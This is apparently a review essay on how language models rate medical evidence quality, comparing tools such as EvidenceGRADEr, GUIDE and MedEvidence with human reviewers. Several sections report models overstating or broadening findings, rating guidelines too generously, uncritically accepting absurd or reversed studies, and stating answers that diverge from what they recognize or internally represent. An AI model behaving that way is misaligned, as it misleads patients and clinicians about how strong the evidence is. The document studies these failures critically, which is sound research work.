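Judging bias in the selection of the reported result depends largely on access to the trial's plan. When neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor the three reviewers had studied the protocols, they agreed on 94% of trials, but Claude agreed with the Cochrane authors on only 74%. But supplying the documents is not always enough. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues gave Claude 2 a summary of the protocol or registry entry where one existed, and its kappa was still lowest in this domain.

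Models judge randomization more dependably than any other domain, because investigators often report how they generated the sequence and who kept it hidden. A reviewer can check a model's answer in this domain by reading one or two sentences.

Results for non-randomized studies are mixed. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues cite earlier work in which ChatGPT and human raters had only limited agreement. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* mentions a 2025 study by Xia and colleagues in which models did well on cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time without assigning treatments. Xia's team used the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, a checklist with explicit criteria. The ROBINS-I tool is likely to be harder for models because assessors must identify the possible confounders themselves.

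## How well models rate the certainty of a body of evidence

A rater who has judged the risk of bias in every trial still has to decide whether the trials agree, how precise their combined result is and how well they fit the question, none of which can be determined from a single trial report.

Even collecting the right results is difficult. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that one study's results may be spread over a main report, supplements, a registry entry and later papers. One report may also give the same outcome for several time points and patient groups. A model may correctly copy a six-month figure from one trial and a twelve-month figure from another, then wrongly pool them. Xie and colleagues traced the outputs of three automated systems and found that such mismatches changed the statistics and carried through to the final report.

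### EvidenceGRADEr and URSE

*Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Simon Šuster and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvidenceGRADEr, a classifier built around SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers. Šuster's team extracted the GRADE ratings of 13,440 bodies of evidence from 2,252 Cochrane reviews, then trained the classifier on most of the reviews and tested it on the rest.

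For each reason to lower a rating, they report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted downgrades that the reviewers had made) with recall (the share of the reviewers' downgrades that the classifier predicted). If reviewers downgraded a share *p* of the evidence, a program that always answers "downgrade" has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). The third column of the table uses this formula.

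| Reason | Share downgraded | F1, always "downgrade" | F1, EvidenceGRADEr | F1, EvidenceGRADEr without review text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 59% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Imprecision | 55% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Inconsistency | 16% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Indirectness | 10% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Publication bias | 5% | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

EvidenceGRADEr's scores for risk of bias and imprecision are high, but only 0.04 above those of a program that ignores the evidence. It beats that program by much more on indirectness and publication bias, where its scores are low because few reviewers downgraded for either reason.

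Those are also the two reasons for which the classifier depends most on the text of the review. Its inputs included the review's abstract, plain-language summary and authors' conclusions. Cochrane authors often state the certainty of the evidence in these passages, so the classifier could get part of the answer from them. Šuster's team considers the text a legitimate additional input, and suggests the version without it for reviewers who have pooled their data but not yet written anything. For risk of bias and inconsistency, that version scores below the program that always answers "downgrade".

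For the overall grade, EvidenceGRADEr had an average F1 of 0.49 across the four levels, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. When the team merged the levels into two, high or moderate against low or very low, F1 rose to 0.74. On the four-level scale, the predicted grade differed from the reviewers' grade by an average of 0.77 of a level. The paper notes that this is within one level, but it is only slightly better than the 0.80 from always answering "low". A second version, trained to predict the grade as a number, reduced the error to 0.62 but had a lower F1.

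The test probably also left out some of the hardest cases. The team discarded any body of evidence whose listed downgrades did not add up to its grade. Most of these mismatches came from faults in the extraction software, but the filter would also have removed cases where reviewers counted two borderline problems as a single downgrade.

URSE, a tool described in *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025), applies a fixed algorithm to an adapted version of GRADE. On 115 Cochrane reviews, it agreed with the human grade 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Hartling's two experienced reviewers also had a kappa of 0.44 with each other on bronchiolitis.

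URSE's accuracy on the separate components was much higher, except for risk of bias:

| Component | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecision (number of participants) | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Heterogeneity (I²) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Quality of the review's methods | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Risk of bias | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The labels suggest why, since counting participants is much easier than deciding whether a confidence interval rules out a trivial benefit, and reading I² is easier than judging whether the trials conflict. The labels also omit indirectness and publication bias, two of GRADE's reasons for downgrading, and include the quality of a review's methods, which is not one of those reasons. URSE could therefore get nearly every count right and still disagree with the reviewers about more than a third of the grades. Its developers advise against full automation because GRADE depends on judgment and on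 understanding how researchers produced the evidence.

### Direct tests of language models

Very few studies have compared GRADE ratings from modern language models with human ones. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) found 47 studies of automated guideline work published up to the end of 2025. None of the tools it labels as automating GRADE is a chatbot. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which searched up to February 2025, found 20 studies of 12 tools, half of them still experimental and dependent on human oversight. In *From Questions to Clinical Recommendations*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built Quicker, a chatbot-based system that compiles GRADE evidence profiles, and they present it as an aid to human reviewers.

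*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest direct test. In its system, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each grade the evidence, and a medical specialist steps in when they disagree. The reference standard was 300 evidence profiles from eye-care guidelines by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England. The models worked from the extracted outcomes and pooled effects, and the paper does not list NICE's conclusions among the inputs. Each stage started from NICE's own materials, so mistakes in finding studies or copying data did not affect the grades.

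| | Agreement with NICE, GUIDE with a specialist | Best constant answer in the EvidenceGRADEr data |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 83% | 59% |
| Imprecision | 92% | 55% |
| Inconsistency | 89% | 84% |
| Indirectness | 90% | 90% |
| Final grade | 86% | 34% |

Lin and colleagues report no kappa and no constant-answer baseline, so the baseline in the last column comes from the Cochrane ratings that Šuster's team collected. It is only a rough guide, since NICE's ratings may be distributed differently and may separate serious problems from very serious ones. Still, it suggests that 90% agreement on indirectness may not show much skill, while 92% on imprecision probably does. GUIDE does not rate publication bias.

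Those figures are for models and a specialist together. When Lin and colleagues removed the specialist and the second model, GPT-4.1 alone matched NICE on 69% of final grades and 70% of risk-of-bias judgments. Its typical mistake was to overlook missing information. If a report said only that investigators had used "sealed" envelopes to assign treatments, GPT-4.1 often concluded that nobody could have known the next assignment in advance. The specialists treated the lack of further detail as a sign of possible bias.

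Each specialist had more than ten years' experience in the field and may have known the NICE guidelines, so some of the 17-point difference in final grades may come from memory rather than judgment. Lin and colleagues kept the specialists out of the last stage, drafting recommendations, for this reason, but still had them take part in the grading.

The models may also have memorized NICE's ratings, since NICE had published at least some of these guidelines years before the models' release. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues ran GUIDE on six questions from guidelines published after both models were released. But this time GUIDE had to find its own studies, and its selection differed slightly from NICE's, so Lin and colleagues did not compare the grades. They report only that all of GUIDE's recommendations pointed in the same direction as NICE's. The test therefore does not show whether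 the models can grade evidence they haven't seen before.

A final grade can match even when some of the domain ratings behind it are wrong. If errors in the four domains were independent and every error changed the grade, the agreement rates in the table would produce the right final grade only 61% of the time (0.83 × 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.92). The final grade was actually right 86% of the time. Errors probably cluster in the same profiles, and some don't change the grade. Evidence with many problems is rated very low even if the rater misses some of them, and missing a problem in one domain can cancel out wrongly finding one in another. Some of the gap may also arise because GUIDE assesses risk of bias for each study, while the final grade covers the whole body of evidence.

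GUIDE did nearly as well outside ophthalmology, with 82% agreement on final grades across 20 questions from cardiology, endocrinology, gastroenterology and respiratory medicine. Lin and colleagues also used it to update a NICE recommendation on lenses for cataract surgery. The two models disagreed on only 6 of 291 GRADE ratings, all about indirectness. Both models could still be wrong when they agree, and if both had rated a trial too favourably because of the word "sealed", GUIDE would not have flagged a disagreement for the specialists to settle.

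MetaRigor uses a language model to interpret the studies and ordinary programs to do the calculations, apply any GRADE rules that can be written as code, and check that each cited passage exists. For each task, Xie and colleagues limit the model to specified facts, which should prevent it from using the review authors' conclusions. When they tested MetaRigor on material from 102 published reviews, it matched the reference on 80.2% of judgments about individual GRADE domains.

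In the EvidenceGRADEr data, always giving the more common answer in each of the five domains would match an average of 76% of yes-or-no judgments, so MetaRigor's 80.2% is not obviously a large improvement. That result may be more impressive if MetaRigor also had to get the severity of each problem right. But if its errors are independent across domains, it would get all five right for only about a third of outcomes. EvidenceGRADEr identified the exact set of reasons for 29% of outcomes.

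GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both date from early 2025, so GUIDE's 69% for a model working alone is probably a poor estimate of what the best models of December 2026 can do.

### Rating the review instead of the evidence

More studies have tested models on a related task, judging how well a systematic review was done. ROBIS is a tool for rating a review's risk of bias, and AMSTAR 2 is a checklist for rating how much confidence readers can have in its results. Neither tool grades the underlying evidence. For example, a faultless review that finds only two tiny trials would deserve a high confidence rating on AMSTAR 2 but a very low grade on GRADE.

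*Automated analyses of risk of bias and critical appraisal of systematic reviews* (Forero, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen on appraising 20 systematic reviews. Gemini agreed most often with human experts, at 58% on ROBIS and 70% on AMSTAR 2. Some chatbots underestimated the risk of bias or overstated how much confidence the reviews deserved.

Other studies have found that models rate guidelines too generously. Altammami and colleagues describe two in which models used AGREE II, a tool for appraising guideline quality. The models gave higher scores than people did, by an average of 12.5% in one study and by 22 to 60 percentage points, depending on the domain, in the other. GPT-4.1's mistake about sealed envelopes was also too generous. Models might make all these errors because they accept reassuring wording as proof, but none of the studies tested that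 explanation.

Models do much better when the questions are narrow. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment of the methodological quality*, Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on 100 reviews, using a checklist of 27 yes-or-no questions about each review's reported methods. The best was a version of GPT-3.5, by then an old model, that they had trained on 300 other reviews. It agreed with human reviewers on 96.5% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.90. When they had it rate the same reviews 60 times, its answers to 18 of the 27 questions never changed.

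*Can AI assess literature like experts?* compared ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 with human raters on four tools (PEDro, CASP, AMSTAR 2 and RoB 2), using an index that is lower when ratings agree more closely. The index was 0.167 for PEDro and 0.252 for CASP, two checklists with well-defined criteria, and averaged 0.422 over all four tools. If that average weights the tools equally, AMSTAR 2 and RoB 2 average about 0.63.

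Woelfle, Ioannidis and Hemkens (2024), in *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, found that earlier models working alone appraised evidence less accurately than people. On AMSTAR, the predecessor of AMSTAR 2, a person and a model together reached 91 to 95% accuracy, but only after deferring 27 to 30% of the ratings.

### A fixed rule and a model on the same trials

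Fixed rules and free judgment lead to different errors. Suppose four much larger trials of the inhaler replace the earlier ones. As before, the numbers are invented, and the smallest reduction worth having is 20 admissions per 1,000 patients.

| Trial | Admitted, inhaler | Admitted, placebo | Fewer admissions per 1,000 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 905 of 5,000 | 1,000 of 5,000 | 19 (4 to 34) |
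| G | 850 of 5,000 | 1,000 of 5,000 | 30 (15 to 45) |
| H | 810 of 5,000 | 1,000 of 5,000 | 38 (23 to 53) |
| J | 765 of 5,000 | 1,000 of 5,000 | 47 (32 to 62) |

The pooled result is 34 fewer admissions per 1,000, with an I² of 58%. Even a random-effects model gives an interval from 22 to 45, entirely above the threshold. All four reports say that staff assigned treatments with sealed envelopes, but give no other details about the assignment.

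*GRADE analysis*, an online manual of decision rules, classes inconsistency as "very serious" when I² is at least 50% and the results cross a threshold. Trial F's estimate is just below the threshold of 20 and the others are above it, so on a natural reading the rule applies and lowers the certainty of the evidence from high to low. That is too harsh, because every trial found a benefit, three of the four found an important one, and Trial F missed the threshold by only one admission per 1,000. A rater following *Core GRADE 3* would probably not downgrade at all. If six fewer people in Trial F's inhaler group had been admitted to hospital, its estimate would have passed 20 and the "very serious" label would no longer apply.

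The manual also marks indirectness as "Not developed", so its rules would not lower the grade even if all the participants had been in their thirties and the patients in question were over 70.

A language model with no fixed rule could avoid both mistakes by comparing the four estimates directly instead of relying on I², and by detecting that the participants were too young. But if it made GPT-4.1's mistake, it would treat the sealed envelopes as proof of proper concealment and leave the grade at high. Staff can hold a thin envelope up to the light, or open several and choose one, unless precautions prevent it, and these reports don't mention any. A rater who treated the missing details as Lin's specialists did would probably lower the grade to moderate.

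The rule rates the certainty of the evidence as low, the model rates it as high, and a careful person might well rate it as moderate. The rule's mistake is easier to find because anyone can read the rule and see that it will treat similar evidence the same way every time, whereas finding the model's mistake requires going back to the trial reports.

Splitting the work between a model and a program, as MetaRigor does, would not by itself correct either mistake. The program would still apply any crude cut-off written into it, and the model could still misread the envelopes.

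### GRADErater and the Core GRADE project

The GRADE Working Group has decided to start with rules. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, which is to be the group's official tool for rating certainty. The principles behind it include compliance with current GRADE guidance, transparency, human oversight and explicit decision rules. The team wrote rules for every domain from official GRADE sources, and GRADE experts validated them. The rules cover ordinary meta-analyses, which compare two treatments, and network meta-analyses, which compare several at once.

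A first version of GRADErater is online, and the team is evaluating its rules and interface. A revised version will then need the Working Group's formal approval. After the launch, the developers plan to add features based on generative AI and connect GRADErater to GRADEpro, the software many reviewers use to prepare their GRADE tables. Several of the developers also worked on the GPT-3.5 tool that did so well on yes-or-no items, so unfamiliarity with language models doesn't explain their choice to launch without them.

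Writing rules from official sources still requires choices, because the sources sometimes conflict. For example, the Cochrane handbook and *Core GRADE 2* give different instructions on when to check sample size, so GRADErater has to follow one or the other. Reviewers who use it will then agree with each other more often, but partly because the developers have made the choice for them.

The group behind Core GRADE is building a separate tool that leaves more of these choices to the reviewer. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, lists what the reviewer must specify or check, including:

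- the question itself and the source for patients' baseline risk
- the threshold for rating certainty and, if it is the smallest important difference, its value for every outcome
- whether an estimate is so close to zero that the claim to grade should be "little to no effect"
- a fixed-effect or random-effects model
- the point at which high-risk studies dominate the evidence
- any subgroup analyses, and which group the reviewer expects to benefit more

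Several of these choices changed Anna's and Ben's grades for the inhaler. If a tool has reviewers make these choices first, it doesn't have to infer them, and two reviewers who get different grades can see which choice caused the difference.

Guyatt wants to keep people in charge mainly because he thinks AI cannot yet replace the "nuanced, context-sensitive deliberation" that Core GRADE requires. He also thinks that moving from evidence to recommendations, which involves patients' values, costs and fairness, is well beyond current models, though he accepts that this may change. He bases both claims on his group's experience rather than on test results.

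A better argument for leaving some items on the list to people is that they depend on what patients want. Trials can't show how many hospital admissions an inhaler must prevent to be worth the trouble, so even a more capable model could only suggest a figure. This argument doesn't cover every item. Once someone has set the threshold, it largely determines whether an estimate is close enough to zero, and a model could reasonably propose a source for baseline risk. Guyatt's group intends to make its tool justify all its key decisions so that a person can check them.

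## Whether weak evidence changes the answers models give

A model that can grade evidence on request may still answer an ordinary question without taking the grade into account. Suppose a model rates the evidence on the inhaler as low, as Anna did, and a patient then asks whether the inhaler will keep her out of hospital. If the model answers "yes" rather than "it may", she won't learn that the evidence is weak, however well the model can grade it. Few people ask a chatbot for a GRADE rating, so most users rely on it to account for weak evidence without being asked.

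In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein (2024) gave models contentious questions along with web pages that argued for opposite answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) summarizes the study as showing that models often put surface relevance ahead of deeper reasoning. A close match to the question swayed models more than signs of reliability such as scientific references. But contentious questions have no agreed answer, so this kind of test can't show that a model was wrong to be convinced.

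### Answering from the reviewers' own studies

Cochrane reviews provide published conclusions against which models' answers can be checked. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews into MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the same outcome with another. The model receives the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Insufficient data" is correct if the reviewers found no usable data on the question, and "uncertain effect" if they analysed some data but could not draw a conclusion.

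Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers correct (95% confidence interval 56.4 to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Always answering "no difference", the most common answer, would score about 33%. Every model failed on 53 of the questions.

The models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. Their accuracy also rose with the certainty of evidence the reviewers reported. DeepSeek V3 answered 92.45% of questions correctly when all the studies agreed with the review's conclusion, but only 41.21% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models, unlike human experts, lack scepticism towards poor evidence.

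They also tried a prompt that cast the model as a Cochrane author who assesses risk of bias. It told the model to summarize each article, grade the evidence using a table, and then answer the question from its summaries. Accuracy still rose with the certainty of the evidence. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%.

This prompt is a poor test of whether grading helps. Its table ranks evidence mostly by type of study, so nearly every randomized trial gets one of the top two letters. The model grades each article separately instead of grading the studies as a body, which omits most of what GRADE covers. The model also answered from summaries, which may have left out numbers it needed.

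### Other explanations for the pattern

The figures for agreement between studies, which look the worst for the models, are partly circular. Polzak and colleagues decided whether a study agreed with the review by giving DeepSeek V3 the question with only that study and checking whether it chose the review's answer. When a question has one study, this is almost the same as the test itself, so "agreement" mostly means that DeepSeek V3 gets the question right. When a question has several studies, zero agreement means that none of them alone led DeepSeek V3 to the review's answer. Some of the 41% it still got right may therefore reflect skill in combining studies.

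The rise in accuracy with certainty is linked to the models' trouble with "uncertain effect". Reviewers who can't draw a conclusion seldom rate the evidence highly, so most "uncertain effect" questions have low-certainty evidence. A model that avoids that answer will score lower on weak evidence even if it judges all other questions equally well at every level of certainty. There is also no human score for comparison, because the reviewers' answers are treated as correct. A second team of reviewers would probably agree with the first less often on weak evidence too.

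"Uncertain effect" and "no difference" are hard to tell apart. The annotators used "no difference" whenever a review reported "no significant difference", a phrase that authors also apply to trials too small to show anything. The basic prompt listed the five answers without defining them. Four of the cases that Polzak and colleagues describe show how fine the line can be:

| Question | Studies | Review's answer | DeepSeek V3's answer | Models correct |
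|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do school contacts of a COVID-19 case catch the virus more often with daily testing than with isolation? | One trial; ratio of symptomatic infections 0.96 (0.75 to 1.22) | Uncertain effect | No difference | 0 of 24 |
| Does drainage after pelvic surgery affect how often lymph collects in pockets? | Two trials with mixed results | No difference | Uncertain effect | 0 of 24 |
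| Does closing a hole in the heart prevent more strokes than drugs do? | Three trials; no significant benefit in the main analyses, but one in secondary analyses | No difference | Uncertain effect | 16 of 24 |
| Does closer monitoring of stomach contents affect the risk of a bowel disease in newborns? | One trial of 87 infants; 2 cases in one group and none in the other | Uncertain effect | Uncertain effect | 1 of 24 |

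DeepSeek V3 lost marks on the drainage and heart surgery questions because its answers expressed more doubt than the reviewers did. Two trials published in 2017, CLOSE and REDUCE, later supported its doubt on the heart surgery question by finding that closing the hole prevents strokes in selected patients. Its answer on the newborns was the only one to include the point that two cases among 87 infants can't settle the question.

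MedEvidence also gives no credit for hedging. Its annotators recorded both "X may reduce Y" and "X reduces Y" as "lower", so a model that gives the same unhedged answer on low-certainty and high-certainty evidence gets full marks for both. The benchmark can show when a model should have declined to answer, but not when it should have answered more cautiously.

Models may also have missed flaws because they had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles. For the rest they had just the abstract, which rarely mentions how staff concealed the assignment of treatments or how many participants dropped out. Missing text can't explain the error on school testing, where the full text was available. The reviewers doubted the result partly because test data for staff were available from only 76% of the control schools and 83% of the others. DeepSeek V3 didn't mention the missing data. It also relied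 on symptomatic infections when the question was about all infections.

The best example of credulity is a question about methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. The trial's abstract reported that fatigue fell significantly on the drug, while a smaller fall on placebo was not significant. Because both groups improved, this does not show that the drug beat the placebo. The reviewers compared the two improvements directly and found no difference. DeepSeek V3 repeated the abstract's result and answered that fatigue was lower on the drug. None of the 24 models answered correctly. The abstract mentioned the improvement on placebo, so the model could have identified the problem without any other information.

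MedEvidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its developers draw. The models of early 2025 seldom answered that the evidence was too weak to settle a question, and they sometimes accepted a study's own account of its result without questioning it. These results do not show that the models were insensitive to the quality of evidence in general.

Wang and Chen tested a newer model, GPT-5, on questions based on 8,533 Cochrane abstracts. The model received neither the reviews nor the studies, so it had to rely on memory. It chose "yes", "no" or "no evidence" and was right 67.8% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have scored 61%.

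GPT-5 did worst on the 1,054 questions whose correct answer was "no evidence", with an F1 of 0.33. It found 37% of those questions, and 30% of its "no evidence" answers were correct, so it must have given that answer about 1,300 times. That is more often than the answer was correct, which doesn't fit Wang and Chen's interpretation that the model reports uncertainty too rarely. GPT-5 gave the answer often enough, but usually to the wrong questions. Some of the errors may lie in the reference answers, which GPT-4o wrote. In a manual check of 100, Wang and Chen found 86 fully consistent with the abstract.

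### Trials of hammers and mustard gas

A model that takes trial reports at face value should give answers that match them even when they are absurd. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, using the 203 MedEvidence questions that have a definite answer. They replaced the treatment's name in both the question and the studies with a nonsense word (such as "blirbex"), a real treatment for another condition, an everyday object or a poison, and left everything else unchanged.

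In one of the original trials, children with ear infections received ibuprofen or a placebo. After 48 hours, 7% of the ibuprofen group were still in pain, compared with 25% of the placebo group. The altered version replaced ibuprofen with a "hammer". HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a model trained for medicine, answered that the hammer relieved pain better than the placebo.

Mo and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any studies, the models answered "uncertain" more often for the false treatments than for the real ones, so they could partly distinguish the two. When given the altered studies, they answered largely as they had for the originals. For poisons, up to 80% of the outputs gave no indication that anything was odd. In the four models with accessible probabilities, the median probability of the chosen answer stayed above 0.9.

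A sceptical prompt made models more cautious, but not much better at choosing when to be cautious. It told them to question whether claims were plausible and consistent, and to lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence seemed weak, contradictory or implausible. Models then answered "uncertain" more often, but for real treatments as well as false ones. With this prompt, switching from a real treatment to a false one raised the average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

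Some of this behavior is reasonable. A model should accept a trial of "blirbex", since new drugs often have names like that. Some models seem to have treated the strange word as a mistake. Qwen2.5-7B wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)" in its answer about the ear infections, apparently recognizing that the trial really tested ibuprofen. A person who found "hammer" in an otherwise ordinary report might make the same correction, though a careful person would say that they had made it.

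The experiment also varies how believable the result is, which is not among GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating. The hammer trial has the same design, numbers and dropouts as the ibuprofen trial, so a rater who followed the rules strictly would give both the same grade. Readers should still be less confident in the hammer result, because everything else people know about hammers counts against it. The results are therefore better evidence that models fail to weigh studies against background knowledge than that they fail to notice when a study is weak.

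### Credulity or obedience

A model that accepts a false study may be following its training or the user's instructions. Developers train models to stick to supplied documents so that they make up less, and a person who asks for an answer based on five papers usually doesn't want the model to add its own opinions.

This objection is strongest against MedMeta, a benchmark that Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) built from 81 meta-analyses. A model is given the title of a meta-analysis and the abstracts of its studies, and writes a conclusion. Three language models then score it from 0 to 5 for similarity to the published conclusion. In one version of the task, Ha and colleagues first had a model reverse the findings in every abstract.

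| | Title only | Real abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.80 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.70 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

All seven models scored between 0.98 and 1.19 on the reversed abstracts, well below their scores from the title alone. Ha and colleagues describe current models as "obedient synthesizers rather than critical reasoners" and report that every model turned the false findings into a coherent false conclusion.

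The prompt required models to base the conclusion strictly on the supplied text, add no outside knowledge, and not comment on whether the text was complete. The prompt used to reverse the findings asked for medically plausible results. A model could have flagged a suspicious abstract only by breaking its instructions, and it would have scored badly anyway because a warning doesn't resemble the published conclusion.

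It is unclear whether the models should have kept their original answers. The typical meta-analysis came with 11 abstracts, and a model should often change its answer when 11 plausible abstracts contradict what it learned in training. A model that relied on its training might have kept recommending activated protein C for septic shock after later trials failed to show a benefit.

Mo's experiments separate the two explanations better. Their sceptical prompt asked for doubt, so an obedient model that recognized the absurdity of hammers should have answered "uncertain" far more often. Two models also received a written warning, produced by Gemini 2.5 Flash, that pointed out implausible or dangerous claims in the studies, and were told to take it into account. In a separate test, the same two models first answered from memory and then saw that answer next to the studies. Both methods made the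 models somewhat more likely to notice the problem, but they usually still followed the studies. The prompts didn't tell them to use only the supplied text, so such an instruction can't explain this. Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of a warning.

A cleaner experiment would keep a trial's result the same and change only its quality, for example by removing the blinding or adding dropouts. A model can follow an instruction to use only the supplied studies and still express less confidence in them if the text describes their flaws. The instruction therefore wouldn't explain an answer that stayed the same as the flaws got worse. None of the studies discussed here ran this experiment with clinical trials.

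### How far a single result moves a model

Newer models have done something close to this in biology. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. They then revealed up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each one asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

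Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both passed the most basic check. On average, they raised their probability estimates after supporting results, lowered them after contrary ones and changed them little after inconclusive ones. Weak results therefore affected their answers less than strong ones did.

The models changed their answers too much, though. Igoe and colleagues measured this with a slope, β, which compares how far a model's log-odds moved with how far they should have moved, given how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A β of 1 is ideal, and a lower β means the model overreacted. If β is 0.5, a model that goes from even odds to 4 to 1 (80%) should on average have gone only to 2 to 1 (67%). Every model had a β below 1. It was 0.13 for Qwen3 answering without reasoning, so its changes in log-odds were about eight times too large, and 0.89 for a model that the team had trained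 for the task. The two leading models fell in between.

Although the models overreacted to evidence, their probabilities were too low on average, and their Brier scores were no better than that of a forecaster who always says 50%. Some of this underestimation comes from the test's design. Igoe and colleagues made exactly half of the hypotheses true, but the two outcomes are not balanced in the original data, so it was not unreasonable for a model to rate most hypotheses as likely to fail.

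The models also misjudged which results were relevant. In the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to summaries across the whole genome than to measurements of specific genes, although the experts considered the gene measurements more informative. Each result in this test was a short entry with an effect size and usually a measure of significance, so inconclusive results were easier to spot than reasons for doubt in a trial report.

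### Findings that grow in the summary

People often meet research through a model's summary, where the strength of the evidence depends on small words such as "may" and "in this trial". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

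- described a whole group without a number or quantifier ("parental warmth is protective")
- put a result in the present tense instead of the past
- recommended an action

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained one much more often:

| | Plain request | "Step by step" prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
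| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely, and the newer model did worse than the older ones. But three versions of Claude, including the then-recent 3.7 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Reducing randomness by lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

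For full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in probability when broad conclusions are common.

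Broad conclusions are sometimes justified. GRADE's wording for high-certainty evidence is a plain present-tense "improves", which this study would count as broad. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified each conclusion, so they can't say whether models broadened weak findings more than strong ones. But if a model turns "reduced deaths in this trial" into "reduces deaths" regardless of the trial's quality, it misleads readers most when the finding is weak, because the original wording was their only warning.

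Nobody has established why models do this, but *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a plausible, untested explanation. Developers who try to limit misinformation by tuning models to trust scientific sources may also make the models too ready to believe scientific claims.

Models can recognize an overstatement and still make it. The clearest demonstration comes from outside medicine. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, used 40 questions from newly accepted papers, all still unstudied. When asked directly, GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time and tended to make the questions sound partly studied by overstating what related papers had established. Models recognized most of these overstatements when Zyskind had them check the papers separately.

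Ignorance can't explain a gap of that size. General reluctance to commit can't either, because models that had the papers settling a question correctly identified it as studied in 88 to 100% of ordinary answers. Tayebi Arasteh reports a related gap in medicine between the evidence grades encoded in a model's internal activations and the grades it states. Judging whether a question is unstudied is simpler than judging how strong the evidence on it is, so the 98% probably wouldn't carry over to GRADE ratings. The gap may well carry over, though, and better models may not close it. When Zyskind gave 22 models identical papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgments and their ordinary answers.

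## Whether the grade a model states tracks the evidence

A user can ask a model to grade the strength of evidence. In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested whether such grades track the evidence, using 20,611 graded medical claims and 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Six of the models were adapted for medicine, and four were trained to reason step by step.

Each model was given a bare claim and had to grade it "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low", once without examples and once with eight, two for each grade. For each model, Tayebi Arasteh also trained a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the grade from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probes were trained on 14,425 labelled claims, and the table compares them with the stated grades on another 3,093. The last row is calculated from the paper's counts, which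 include 1,501 test claims labelled "low", and does not appear in the paper.

| | Correct grades (median model) | Rank correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Stated grade, no examples | 22.2% | −0.034 |
| Stated grade, eight examples | 21.8% | 0.075 |
| Probe | 47.1% | 0.342 |
| Guessing at random | 25% | 0 |
| Always answering "low" | 48.5% | undefined |

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal of evidence strength that they do not express. But only three of the 22 probes are right more often than a program that always answers "low".

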